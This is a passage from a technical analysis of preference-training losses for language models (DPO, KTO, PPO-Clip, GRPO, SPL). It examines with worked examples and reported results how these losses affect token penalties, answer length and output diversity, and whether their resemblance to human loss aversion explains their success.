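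### Penalties in GRPO and on individual tokens

GRPO trains on fresh samples, which should limit squeezing, but its correct and incorrect answers to one prompt often share most of their steps. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) reports that penalties on incorrect answers can lower the probability of correct ones, or leave it almost unchanged. Reducing the penalty on the tokens in incorrect answers that most lower this probability improved GRPO on mathematics problems in models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) also derives a score for each token that identifies harmful updates before the trainer makes them.

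*GAW-PO* applies the same idea to DPO. In one of its examples, a rejected solution contains correct arithmetic that the preferred solution also needs, and standard DPO penalizes all of it. The method compares the gradient of each rejected token with the gradient of the preferred answer, and also with the average gradient of preferred answers across the dataset. The larger of the two inner products is the token's score $s_t$, and the weight of its log-ratio in the margin is

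$$w_t=\sigma\!\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_{t'}|s_{t'}|}\right)$$

Tokens that resemble preferred behavior thus get a weaker penalty. The paper's experiments used a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model trained on pairs from a set of about 209,000. Averaged over 11 benchmarks, GAW-PO scored 0.97 points higher than DPO and 0.65 points higher than the best competing method. When $\beta$ became very small, DPO's performance fell sharply, while GAW-PO's kept improving.

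Part of this gain may come from penalizing rejected answers less, rather than from choosing the right tokens. The fraction in the formula lies between −1 and 1, so rejected tokens get weights between 0.27 and 0.73, while preferred tokens keep a weight of 1. This cuts the overall penalty on rejected answers by about half.

The cut also makes the loss oppose a fall in the probability of both answers. Suppose the preferred answer has lost 20 nats relative to the reference model and the rejected one has lost 30. DPO's margin is +10. If every rejected token has a weight of 0.5, the margin becomes $-20+15=-5$, so the loss treats the pair as misordered, and at $\beta=0.1$ the pair's gradient factor rises from 0.27 to 0.62. Since a uniform weight of 0.5 would have this effect, it is the natural baseline for judging token-specific weights.

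*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead weights the tokens of both answers. The method prompts the reference model to judge which answer is better and gives more weight to the tokens the model attends to when it replies. It outperforms SimPO by up to 4% on AlpacaEval. But each answer keeps the same total weight as in DPO, so the method doesn't reduce the overall penalty. Also, a token that is important to the verdict can be one that the preferred answer needs.

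Removing penalties altogether would probably be a mistake. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates DPO's updates into rewards and penalties and finds that each restrains the other at different stages of training. It suggests that penalties may partly explain why DPO generalizes better than SFT.

### Longer answers

Ethayarajh and colleagues found in 2024 that models trained with DPO gave much longer answers if SFT was skipped. These answers rambled and included entire made-up conversations. With KTO, skipping SFT left the average length roughly the same, and Llama models with 13 and 30 billion parameters did about as well without SFT as with it.

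The value curves offer a possible explanation. Under DPO, both answers in a pair can lose probability, which then goes to text outside the data. For a model without SFT, this text could easily include further turns of a conversation, because the model has learned mainly from documents that continue after a question and its answer. KTO's separate weights might limit this shift. Ethayarajh and colleagues did not test this explanation. They compared different curves starting from a model that had already had SFT, and they reported benchmark scores rather than answer lengths.

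The learning rate may also partly explain why KTO kept its answers short. Both methods used DPO's default rate, which was probably too low for KTO, so KTO may have moved less from the starting model. It still moved enough to learn, since it beat DPO without SFT on all three Llama models.

The data can favor longer answers under both DPO and KTO. In the version of UltraFeedback that Huang and colleagues used for their SFT model, preferred answers average 269 tokens and rejected ones 235. Raising the log-probability of every token by 0.1 nats would therefore increase the average margin by 3.4 nats without distinguishing good content from bad. KTO's first update on a pair has the same direction as DPO's, so it starts with the same bias. In Huang and colleagues' other dataset, sampled from a single model, preferred answers are slightly shorter (357 tokens against 366), so the bias reverses.

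To isolate the curve's effect on answer length, a trainer could take one base model without SFT and train separate copies with DPO, standard KTO, and KTO using DPO's concave curve. Each method would use its own best learning rate, and the trainer would compare answer lengths at equal KL divergence from the base model.

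## What does the weighting do to the variety of outputs?

When raters disagree about which of two answers is better, most of these methods train the model to give the majority's answer almost every time. The other answer may also be good, so the outputs can become less varied without becoming better. How much variety is lost depends partly on the value curve, but also on $\beta$ and on whether the training answers come from a fixed dataset or from the policy itself.

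### One split vote under each method

Suppose a prompt has two answers, A and B, and the reference model gives each a probability of 50%. Raters compare them many times, and 60% prefer A. A model that matched the raters would give A 60% of the time, or odds of 1.5 to 1.

DPO's best margin is $\log(1.5)/\beta$ nats, which gives odds of $1.5^{1/\beta}$ for A over B. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, if the winner of each comparison gets a reward of +1 and the loser −1, A averages 0.2 and B averages −0.2. The best policy then has odds of $e^{0.4/\beta}$, which is close to DPO's result because $\log 1.5 \approx 0.405$. IPO's best margin is $0.2/(2\tau)$.

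| Method | $\beta$ or $\tau$ = 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.5 to 1 | 58 to 1 | $4\times10^{17}$ to 1 |
| RL with a KL penalty | 1.5 to 1 | 55 to 1 | $2\times10^{17}$ to 1 |
| IPO | 1.1 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 22,000 to 1 |
| KTO, $\lambda_D=\lambda_U$ | no finite limit | no finite limit | no finite limit |

At 0.1, a common setting, DPO leaves B with 1.7% of the probability and IPO leaves it with 27%. IPO does not reproduce the raters' split in general, though. It would need $\tau=0.25$ for a 60% majority and 0.18 for a 90% majority, whereas DPO with $\beta=1$ matches any split if the reference odds are even. (In practice, the 60% would be a rate across many similar prompts.)

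For KTO, the trainer labels the winner of each comparison good and the loser bad. A is labeled good 60% of the time and B is labeled bad 60% of the time, so the average update favors A. This remains true however large the odds become, as long as the trainer holds the reference point fixed during each update.

KTO's curve flattens, but only after B has become too unlikely to appear in practice. At $\beta=0.1$ and odds of 58 to 1 against B, where DPO's average push is zero, B's implied reward is only −3.4 nats. With a reference point of 0, KTO's push on the odds still has 97% of its starting strength there. It falls to a tenth of its starting strength only when B's probability is around $10^{-16}$.

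In ordinary PPO, the clip slows this process without changing where it ends, because the limits reset each time the trainer refreshes the snapshot. The offline version that Ethayarajh and colleagues tested never refreshes the snapshot and clips the ratio at 0.25 and 4. If the advantages are +1 and −1 and there is no KL penalty, B's bad labels lose their gradient once B falls to 12.5%, a quarter of its starting probability. Its good labels then push it back up, so the odds settle at 7 to 1 in favor of A. This balance holds only if the majority for A is below two thirds. With a larger majority, A's good labels push B down harder than the remaining labels push it up, and B keeps falling. Below that limit, the hard cut-off preserves a minority answer that would disappear under KTO's smooth curve.

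### When the reference model favors the minority answer

If the reference model does not start with even odds, DPO's optimum multiplies its odds by $\big(p/(1-p)\big)^{1/\beta}$, where $p$ is the majority's share. B therefore stays more probable than A whenever

$$p^{1/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(A\mid x)<(1-p)^{1/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(B\mid x)$$

The first half of a theorem in the KTO paper shows that a model trained with DPO can still usually give the answer that DPO's implied reward ranks lower. Suppose the reference model gives A 1% and B 99%, and A is preferred in 60% of comparisons ($p=0.6$). With $\beta=0.1$, DPO multiplies the odds of A by 58, which raises A to only 37%. The implied reward ranks A above B, but the model still usually answers B. At $\beta=1$, B stays more likely than A if it starts above 60%.

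The condition is easy to meet for long answers. The factor of 58 is about 4 nats, so for two 200-token answers, a difference of 0.02 nats per token in the reference model's log-probabilities is enough to cancel it.

By the second half of the theorem, the average update of KTO with equal coefficients raises the odds of A from any starting point. In the 1% example, A needs a margin of 4.6 nats to catch up with B. DPO stops raising the margin at 4.05 nats, while KTO keeps raising it. KTO can still leave B ahead if training stops early, since the theorem gives only the direction of the update.

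Earlier versions of the KTO paper made a stronger claim, that the optimal KTO policy would strictly produce the majority's answer. Whether this is true depends on how the reference point is treated. If it is the KL divergence and moves with the policy, the loss may be lowest when the policy gives that answer less than 100% of the time. For example, suppose the starting model gives both answers equally often and $\beta=10$, which is far above the recommended range. A policy that gives A 90% of the time then has a total loss of 0.82 on the two answers, while one that always gives A has a loss of 0.90.

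Ethayarajh and colleagues present the result as an advantage of KTO in the worst case, when the reference model is badly wrong and the majority is small. Following the majority is an improvement if the 40% are mistaken, but if they have different tastes, DPO's failure to override the reference model preserves an answer that many people want. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that always taking the majority's side conflicts with many theories of fairness, and they warn that widespread use of KTO-trained models could make people's preferences more alike.

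### Coefficients that raise or lower both answers

KTO's coefficients can change the outcome entirely. Near the reference point, all of KTO's slopes are about equal, so the net push on each answer is proportional to

$$\text{A: } 0.6\,\lambda_D-0.4\,\lambda_U\qquad\text{B: } 0.4\,\lambda_D-0.6\,\lambda_U$$

The table assumes a fixed dataset in which A and B appear equally often, and a $\beta$ of 0.1.

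| $\lambda_D$ | $\lambda_U$ | Push on A | Push on B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +0.6 | +0.4 | settles at 1.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 1 | +0.8 | +0.2 | settles at 4 to 1 |
| 1 | 1 | +0.2 | −0.2 | A keeps gaining on B |
| 1 | 2 | −0.2 | −0.8 | both answers lose probability |

When both pushes are positive, KTO behaves like SFT with weighted examples, and the final odds equal the ratio of the pushes. If the model is trained only on good labels, it reproduces the raters' split.

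Once the penalty coefficient exceeds 1.5 times the reward coefficient, A's bad labels outweigh its good ones, and training pushes down both answers. Probabilities must add up to 1, so the probability A and B lose goes to answers no rater has seen. The outputs may well become more varied, but nothing in the data ensures that the new answers are good.

With equal numbers of good and bad labels, the recommended range for $\lambda_D/\lambda_U$ is 1 to 1.5. In that range, the push on B is never positive, so these settings do not protect the minority answer here.

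Much of this follows from converting comparisons into labels, which makes every win for A a loss for B. If raters instead judged each answer separately, and 90% approved of A and 80% of B, the pushes with equal coefficients would be +0.8 and +0.6, and KTO would settle at 57% for A and 43% for B. KL-regularized reinforcement learning with the same labels as rewards of +1 and −1 would end at odds of $e^{0.2/0.1}$, or 7.4 to 1, because its odds depend on the difference between the average rewards. KTO can therefore keep several popular answers when raters approve or reject each answer independently.

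### Majority opinions and the KL penalty

In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) study how the same effect changes whose opinions a model represents. They derive the same optimum for DPO and RLHF and note that practitioners usually set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' odds to a power between 10 and 100. If 80% of people prefer one answer and 20% the other, a model trained to this optimum with $\beta = 0.1$ gives the first answer 99.9999% of the time.

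In one of their examples, a hard geometry problem, 60% of the preferred solutions use synthetic methods (reasoning from figures) and 40% use coordinates, but only coordinates work. If the reference model is equally likely to use either method and $\beta=0.1$, a model at DPO's optimum would have a 16% chance of trying coordinates at least once in ten attempts. A model that kept the 60:40 split would have a 99% chance.

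Slocum and colleagues also argue that the optimal policy would almost always choose the same one of two synonyms, even when people barely prefer one to the other. Whether it does depends on how small $\beta$ is. If raters are exactly indifferent, the formula doesn't change the reference model's odds. If 52% prefer one word, the odds change by a factor of only 2.2 at $\beta=0.1$, but by about 3,000 at $\beta=0.01$.

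Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the KL term. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) appears to reach the opposite conclusion, proving that a KL penalty prevents collapse because the best policy gives a nonzero probability to every answer the reference model can produce. Both results follow from the same formula, since an answer with a nonzero probability of 0.0001% is still very unlikely to appear in a few samples. At its usual strength, the KL term preserves very little variety, but without it the best policy would give only the highest-scoring answer. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* therefore attributes the collapse to the goal of maximizing expected reward, and considers weak regularization an incomplete explanation.

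Raising $\beta$ would restore variety but would also tie the model more closely to the reference model. Slocum and colleagues separate these two effects. The KL penalty is the sum of two terms, one that rewards the policy's entropy (its randomness) and one that penalizes text the reference model finds unlikely. Their method, Soft Preference Learning (SPL), gives the entropy term its own coefficient $\alpha$. For pairs, the loss is

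$$-\log\sigma\big(\alpha\,g_\theta-\beta\,g_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where $g_\theta$ is the preferred answer's log-probability minus the rejected answer's under the policy, and $g_{\text{ref}}$ is the same gap under the reference model. With $\alpha=\beta$ the loss is ordinary DPO. In the A and B example, the odds at the optimum are $1.5^{1/\alpha}$, so raising $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.2 reduces them from 58 to 1 to 7.6 to 1.

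SPL keeps DPO's logistic curve but changes its input, which changes which pairs have the most weight at the start of training. With $\alpha=0.2$ and $\beta=0.1$, a pair whose preferred answer is 20 nats more probable than the rejected one under the reference model starts with a sigmoid factor of 0.12. If the preferred answer is 20 nats less probable, the factor is 0.88. DPO would start both pairs at 0.5.

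To test the method, Slocum and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with DPO and with SPL on human comparisons of dialogues, using $\beta=0.1$. They sampled 16 responses to each of 500 prompts and measured diversity in three ways: distance between numerical representations of the texts' meaning, and logical disagreement and variety of content as judged by a language model. They plotted each diversity measure against three measures of quality, including win rates against GPT-4 on a chatbot benchmark.

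The obvious alternative to SPL is to raise the sampling temperature, which makes each token choice more random without retraining. SPL gave a better trade-off between diversity and quality than DPO with a higher temperature in all nine plots. In six of them, it beat every sampling method tested, including ones that exclude unlikely tokens. DPO produced strings of non-words at temperatures not far above 1, whereas SPL's output stayed mostly readable.

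In a second test, on math problems, standard DPO did best on easy and medium questions. But with 128 attempts at hard grade-school problems, SPL solved 10% more than standard DPO and 4% more than DPO with a higher temperature. SPL needed 84 attempts to match standard DPO's result with 128. Greater variety lowered accuracy on a single attempt, so it is useful mainly when a user or program can check several answers.

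SPL did best with $\alpha$ between DPO's setting and 1, the value at which the optimum would reflect raters' preferences in proportion. Slocum and colleagues suggest that noise may be one reason. Raters disagree in 37% of comparisons in their dialogue data, and much of this is thought to be random error, which a majority vote would remove. Another possible reason is that, under the formula, setting $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.1$ raises the reference model's odds to the power of 0.1. A fluent phrase that was 1,000 times as probable as a garbled one would then be only twice as probable, unless the preference data also favored it.

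### Several correct answers with the same reward

Variety can fall even when a program checks the answers and raters' disagreement is no longer an issue. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the usual objective itself specifies a narrow set of outputs, so even a perfect optimizer would still produce a narrow set.

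The 2026 conference version of the paper gives two reasons. First, linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. At $\beta=0.001$, a reward advantage of 0.01 multiplies the odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Second, when two answers have the same reward, the objective keeps the odds between them the same as in the reference model. If the reference model gives one correct solution a probability of 30% and another 0.3%, the first is still 100 times as likely at the optimum, whatever the value of $\beta$.

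GX-Chen and colleagues propose Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which adds a bonus to good answers that the reference model rarely gives. Two answers are equally probable at the optimum if $R+\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same for both, so at $\beta=0.1$ the rarer solution in this example would need a bonus of $0.1\times\log 100=0.46$. In the terms used for PPO-Clip, MARA changes the advantage but not the shape of the value curve. They report that it increased diversity without reducing quality, both for language models and for models that design molecules.

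The second reason explains why training fails to spread probability over rare solutions, but not why models sometimes solve fewer problems after training. A common measure is Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning with checked answers frequently lowers Pass@k for multiple attempts while raising Pass@1. At the ideal optimum with right/wrong rewards, Pass@k could not fall for any $k$ on the training prompts, because every prompt's success rate would be at least as high as under the reference model.

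One possible explanation is that the model cannot reach the ideal optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyzes this case by comparing how far two available policies are from the ideal one. For 0/1 rewards,

$$\text{difference in distance}=\text{difference in KL from the base model}-\frac{1}{\beta}\times\text{difference in success rate}$$

The paper's qualitative prediction is that a small $\beta$ favors a few safe answers whenever the model can't learn all the correct ones perfectly. Suppose a varied policy is 2 nats from the base model and succeeds 90% of the time, while a narrow one is 10 nats away and always succeeds. At $\beta=0.1$, the varied policy is 7 nats closer to the ideal policy than the narrow one. At $\beta=0.01$, the narrow policy is 2 nats closer.

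Another proposal is to replace the standard reverse KL penalty, which averages the log-ratio over the policy's answers, with forward KL, which averages $\log(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta)$ over the reference model's answers. Forward KL penalizes a policy heavily for dropping an answer that the reference model gives often. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) describes earlier tests with DPO in which reverse KL gave the best accuracy but the worst diversity, while forward KL gave the best diversity with lower accuracy. GX-Chen and colleagues caution that in reinforcement learning the choice between the two matters less than the strength of the penalty and the size of the rewards.

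The two-answer example supports both points. With a forward KL penalty, the best policy is

$$\pi(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda-R(y)}$$

where the constant $\Lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. For average rewards of 0.2 and −0.2, this gives odds of 8 to 1 at $\beta=0.1$ and 80 to 1 at $\beta=0.01$. The reverse penalty gives 55 to 1 and $2\times10^{17}$ to 1. Forward KL is far gentler, but a small enough $\beta$ still makes B rare.

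GRPO's penalty already works this way when answers are fresh and one token long. Its extra weight on each token is $\beta(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta-1)$. Averaging this weight times $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ over the policy's own answers gives

$$\beta\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

which is the gradient of a forward KL penalty. At $\beta=0.04$, the value DeepSeekMath used, the two-answer example would end at about 20 to 1. A reverse penalty of the same strength would end at 22,000 to 1.

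### Training on successes or failures alone

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested how rewards and penalties affect variety. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 math problems, sampling eight answers per problem. One version learned only from correct answers and another only from incorrect ones. They compared both with PPO, GRPO and the original model, using 256 attempts per problem. The table gives Pass@k in percent for the MATH test set and for AIME 2025, a competition exam.

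| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 | AIME, 1 attempt | AIME, 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Rewards only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Penalties only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Rewards at one tenth weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Training on penalties alone raised accuracy on a single attempt almost as much as PPO did, without reducing the number of problems solved in 256 attempts. Training on rewards alone made the model worse on MATH than its untrained version when given four or more attempts. The 5.7-point gap on MATH is stronger evidence than the AIME differences at 256 attempts, which are small given that one problem on a 30-problem exam is worth 3.3 points.

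Entropy on the test set followed the same order. It stayed close to the untrained model's level under penalties alone, fell quickly under rewards alone, and fell more gradually under PPO and GRPO.

Zhu and colleagues explain this by looking at a single update. Rewarding a sampled token lowers the scores of all other tokens, including those that would have led to another correct answer. A penalty instead shifts probability to alternatives that were already likely under the model, as in Ren and Sutherland's analysis. Penalty-only updates stop once the model no longer makes mistakes.

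This explanation is incomplete. Training only with rewards for good answers differs from training only with penalties for bad ones by just a constant shift in the rewards, which doesn't change the average update on answers sampled from the current model. The difference in results must come from something this average leaves out, such as noise, the averaging over tokens within each answer, or updates on answers sampled from an earlier version of the model.

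Noise alone could produce the pattern. Suppose a prompt has two correct answers, each with a probability of 50%, and no wrong ones. Training on penalties alone leaves these probabilities unchanged. But if a batch happens to contain five copies of the first answer and three of the second, training on rewards alone makes the first more likely, and it has no mechanism to restore the balance. Over many batches, these imbalances can accumulate until one answer dominates. GRPO makes no update here either, which may be why it lost less variety than training on rewards alone.

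The result for rewards alone also differs from the KTO example, in which good labels alone preserved the 60:40 split. This is because the KTO example uses a fixed dataset, while here the samples are fresh. As B's probability falls, B is sampled less often, so it gets fewer rewards and its probability falls further.

The advantage of penalties also depends on the model. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B in a mode without extended reasoning, although the model already had strong reasoning skills. On MATH, training with penalties alone gave 94.0% with one attempt and 98.0% with 64, close to GRPO's 93.9% and 98.2%. Training with rewards alone did not improve this model. Both models already had strong mathematical skills, which matters because penalties can only redistribute probability among answers that a model already has a reasonable chance of giving.

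### How the clip changes entropy

Whether an update makes outputs more or less varied depends on its sign and the token's probability. The four tokens from the earlier example, with probabilities of 70%, 20%, 9% and 1%, have an entropy of 0.83 nats. The table shows the entropy after one gradient step of size 1 on a single token, assuming the four scores can move independently.

| Update | On the 70% token | On the 1% token |
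|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.68 | 1.08 |
| Penalty | 0.96 | 0.63 |

Rewarding a common token or penalizing a rare one concentrates the distribution, and the opposite updates spread it out. Since a model mostly samples common tokens, most of its rewards go to them, which tends to lower entropy over a training run.

PPO-Clip mainly restricts the updates in the right-hand column. Rewarding the common token raises its probability by 12% and penalizing it lowers it by 15%, so neither step reaches the usual limits of 0.8 and 1.2 times the old probability. The steps on the rare token would take it to 4.3% or 0.2%, far past those limits. If the trainer splits these steps into smaller updates within one round, the clip cuts them short. The upper limit therefore limits the update that would add the most variety, and the lower limit limits the one that would remove the most.

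This supports raising the upper limit to 1.28 and leaving the lower one at 0.8, as DAPO does. If a rare token's ratio stops exactly at the limit in every round, its probability takes 13 rounds to rise from 1% to 10% with a limit of 1.2, and 10 rounds with 1.28. The change helps modestly, and only if the rare token leads to a good answer often enough to earn the rewards.

Clipping can change the direction of the total update, because it removes some tokens' gradients and keeps others. In this example, it removes a reward that would have raised entropy and keeps one that lowers it. Zhu and colleagues argue that clipping leaves their analysis qualitatively unchanged because it reduces the size of updates but not their direction, but this is true only for each token separately.

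### Separating the curve from everything else

None of these experiments separates the value curve's effect on variety from the effects of $\beta$, the data and the sampling. Zhu and colleagues compared PPO and GRPO on the same problems, but the two methods compute advantages differently, and the study did not include DPO or KTO. Slocum and colleagues compared DPO only with a modified version of DPO.

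Even a direct comparison of PPO, DPO and KTO would be hard to interpret without further controls. PPO normally trains on answers newly generated by the model, while DPO and KTO usually train on a fixed dataset. Using the same $\beta$ for DPO and KTO would not make them comparable either. In DPO, $\beta$ determines how far training shifts the model towards the majority's choice when annotators disagree about a pair of answers, while in KTO it determines only how quickly an example's effect on training fades. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) before feedback training can also matter, since *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) cites studies in which SFT alone reduced the variety of outputs.

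Slocum and colleagues came closest to a controlled test. They kept the data, $\beta$ and the logistic curve the same and changed only $\alpha$, which made the outputs much more varied. The curve's shape alone therefore does not determine how varied a model's answers are.

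## Does the resemblance to human loss aversion explain why these methods work?

Ethayarajh and colleagues claim that DPO and PPO-Clip train better models than ordinary supervised fine-tuning partly because they are human-aware losses (HALOs). They make a separate claim that HALOs work partly because they reflect biases in human decision-making, such as loss aversion. Ethayarajh puts the second claim more strongly in the 2024 slides *Human-Aware Losses for Alignment*, saying that the best-performing losses "capture key cognitive biases in human decision-making".

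These methods could work well for reasons other than their resemblance to human loss aversion. A loss that flattens out may train better models because it stops updating them on answers they have already learned, whether or not people's sense of gain flattens too. Ethayarajh and colleagues chose the name "human-aware losses" by analogy with hardware-aware algorithms, which engineers design around the limits of a chip. They do not claim that a simple formula captures human behavior.

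### Four losses on seven models

To test the first claim, Ethayarajh and colleagues compared two HALOs, DPO and an offline version of PPO-Clip, with SLiC and conditional fine-tuning. They trained four Pythia models with 1.4 to 12 billion parameters and three Llama models with 7, 13 and 30 billion, all on the same mix of three public preference datasets. GPT-4 then compared each model's answers with the answers that SFT would have used as targets.

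The HALOs did at least as well as the other two losses on every model, but the gap was statistically significant only on the two models with at least 13 billion parameters, both Llamas. Only these two won at least half of their comparisons, and only when trained with a HALO. Up to 7 billion parameters, feedback training added almost nothing to SFT, so the smaller models provide little evidence about any of the losses.

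Testing more models and prompts would make the gap between DPO and SLiC more certain, but the test would still cover only four losses. Even if HALO status had no effect and the losses differed for other reasons, the two HALOs would take the top two places one time in six.

The four losses also differ in more than HALO status:

| Loss | HALO? | Reference model? | Pushes down bad answers? | Where the push fades |
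|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | yes | yes | yes | gradually |
| Offline PPO | yes | yes | yes | at a cut-off |
| SLiC | no | no | yes | at a cut-off, except for its language-modelling term |
| Conditional fine-tuning | no | no | no, it learns them under a "bad" marker | nowhere |

Of the four losses compared, only the two HALOs have a reference model, so the reference model could account for the whole gap. Tang and colleagues' summarization experiments suggest the same. When they gave SLiC's hinge loss a reference model and tuned $\beta$, it did about as well as DPO. The squared loss also did about as well, and it has a reference model but is not a HALO, because its value curve falls beyond the target.

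Other results in the KTO paper also make the division between HALOs and non-HALOs less clear. On a 7-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback, KTO averaged 39.9 over six benchmarks and DPO averaged 36.1. ORPO, which has no reference model and is not a HALO, averaged 35.7. A version of KTO that replaces the reference model with a uniform distribution, which gives every answer the same probability, averaged 38.8. If a uniform distribution does not count as a reference model, this version is not a HALO, yet it beat DPO. If it does count, SLiC's calibration loss is also a HALO by the same reasoning.

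The first claim is about outperforming supervised training, and Ethayarajh and colleagues ran one experiment that compares KTO with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the same data, using only good answers. At $\beta=0.1$, KTO averaged 31.1 and SFT 29.7. The whole lead came from GSM8K, where KTO scored 12.5% and SFT 1%. On the other five benchmarks, SFT averaged 35.5 and KTO 34.8. Without bad answers to learn from, a HALO had little general advantage over supervised training.

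On the first claim, Ethayarajh and colleagues say only that existing HALOs beat existing alternatives and that no HALO is best in every setting. Ethayarajh also lists as an open question whether the loss matters at all for performance on a given task once there is enough data. The follow-up work in the slides mostly compares KTO with DPO, which are both HALOs, so those comparisons cannot show whether being a HALO helps.

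### Offline PPO with rewards of +1 and −1

Offline PPO trains on a fixed dataset, with a reward of +1 for each preferred answer and −1 for each rejected one. Ethayarajh and colleagues kept the snapshot fixed and widened the clipping interval to 0.25–4. They also added a KL penalty and a small separate network to predict rewards, because training was unstable without such changes.

This version matched DPO on every model except the 30-billion-parameter Llama, where it did significantly worse. Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that even the simplest rewards can work if the loss has the right built-in tendencies, which challenges the usual emphasis on learning a reward model. But DPO is also trained only on which answer won, so the +1 and −1 rewards give offline PPO about the same information as DPO gets.

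Offline PPO and DPO performed equally well on six models, even though their losses flatten at very different points. In a 200-token good answer, offline PPO's clip stops pushing up the last token only after the answer's log-probability has risen by at least 277 nats (1.39 per token), although the KL penalty resists the change earlier. DPO's weight falls to a tenth of its starting value at a margin of 29 nats when $\beta=0.1$. The ties suggest that the exact shape of the loss curve matters little, but most of them are weak evidence because five of the six models never matched the SFT targets. Of the two models where training clearly helped, the methods tied on one and DPO led on the other.

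### Are the three curves loss-averse?

We can compare each curve with Tversky and Kahneman's by dividing its slope at a loss by its slope at a gain of the same size. For the median person in their study, this ratio is 2.25 at every distance from the reference point.

| Curve | Slope at a loss ÷ slope at an equal gain |
|---|---|
| Median person, money | 2.25 |
| DPO, $z=\pm0.1$ | 1.1 |
| DPO, $z=\pm1$ | 2.7 |
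| DPO, $z=\pm5$ | 148 |
| KTO, default | 1 |
| KTO, recommended range on balanced data, after training | 0.67 to 1 |
| PPO-Clip, good token, ±0.1 nats | 0.82 |
| PPO-Clip, good token, ±0.3 nats | no limit, since the slope at the gain is 0 |

(The second KTO figure assumes that training has put good answers above the reference point and bad ones below it, so that $\lambda_U/\lambda_D$ plays the role of the human factor.)

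Only DPO is loss-averse at every distance from the reference point. KTO has no loss aversion by default, and its recommended settings favor gains, even though Ethayarajh and colleagues derived it directly from the human value curve.

One of the paper's tests used a loss-aversion factor of 2, close to the human value, by setting $\lambda_D=0.5$ and $\lambda_U=1$. Scores were 22 points lower on BBH and 6.5 points lower on GSM8K than with equal coefficients, while the score on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, rose slightly from 30.9 to 32.2. The test covers only one model at one learning rate, but it is the paper's most direct test of loss aversion, and the result counts against the idea that loss aversion helps. KTO also scored lower on GSM8K and BBH when it used DPO's loss-averse curve.

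A more basic problem with the comparison is that the curve for a training loss and the curve for a person have different quantities on their horizontal axes. The students in Tversky and Kahneman's study were responding to dollar amounts they knew they stood to win or lose. The training loss depends on how far training has changed an answer's probability, which a person reading the answer doesn't know. Ethayarajh and colleagues themselves expect that people value text differently from money, and leave it to future work to find out how.

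If human-like losses work because they suit human judgement, their advantage should be larger with human judges than with automatic ones. KTO led DPO by 10.8 points with human judges and by 5.2 points with GPT-4, and Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that their theory may help explain the difference. But this 5.6-point difference is only about one standard error if we treat the four win rates as independent. KTO's largest reported lead, 13.5 points, was on school math problems, which are scored by whether the answer is correct.

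### How people distort probabilities

Prospect theory also says that people misjudge how likely outcomes are, but the HALO definition leaves this out. Liu and two colleagues addressed this part of the theory in *Humanline*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. One of the colleagues, Ethayarajh, also led the KTO paper, so *Humanline* extends the same group's work and is not an independent check.

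The theory ranks outcomes and distorts the probability of doing at least as well as each one. For gains, a typical formula is

$$\Omega(a)=\frac{a^\gamma}{\big(a^\gamma+(1-a)^\gamma\big)^{1/\gamma}}$$

where $a$ is the true probability and $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1 for most people. At $\gamma=1$ there is no distortion.

In the earlier gamble, which pays 50 dollars with probability 0.6 and 100 dollars with probability 0.2, the chance of at least 100 dollars is 0.2, and the chance of at least 50 is 0.8. With Tversky and Kahneman's median of $\gamma=0.61$, these become 0.26 and 0.61. The weight on 100 dollars is therefore 0.26, and the weight on 50 dollars is the difference, 0.35. The best outcome counts for more than its true probability and the ordinary one for much less. (The perceived probabilities of 0.3 and 0.5 that Liu and colleagues use for this gamble are only illustrative.)

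From here, their argument has two main steps. The first concerns why training on fresh samples works better than training on a fixed dataset. If $\omega$ is the distribution that a person perceives and $Q$ the one that supplies the training data, the average value under the two differs by at most

$$\lVert v\rVert_\infty\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\omega\,\|\,Q)}$$

where $\lVert v\rVert_\infty$ is the largest absolute value on the curve. Data that resemble what people perceive therefore give a better estimate of how much people value the model's outputs. Liu and colleagues argue that the model's own samples come closer to this than another model's answers do, because answers from a worse model have unusually low log-ratios and answers from a better model unusually high ones.

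The bound is loose. When values lie between 0 and 1, as in KTO, it guarantees nothing once the KL divergence reaches half a nat. It also requires a bounded value curve, so it doesn't apply to DPO, whose curve has no lower bound. The claim that fresh samples are closer to human perception rests on an illustrative graph and on the assumption that people distort the probabilities of text as they do the probabilities of monetary outcomes.

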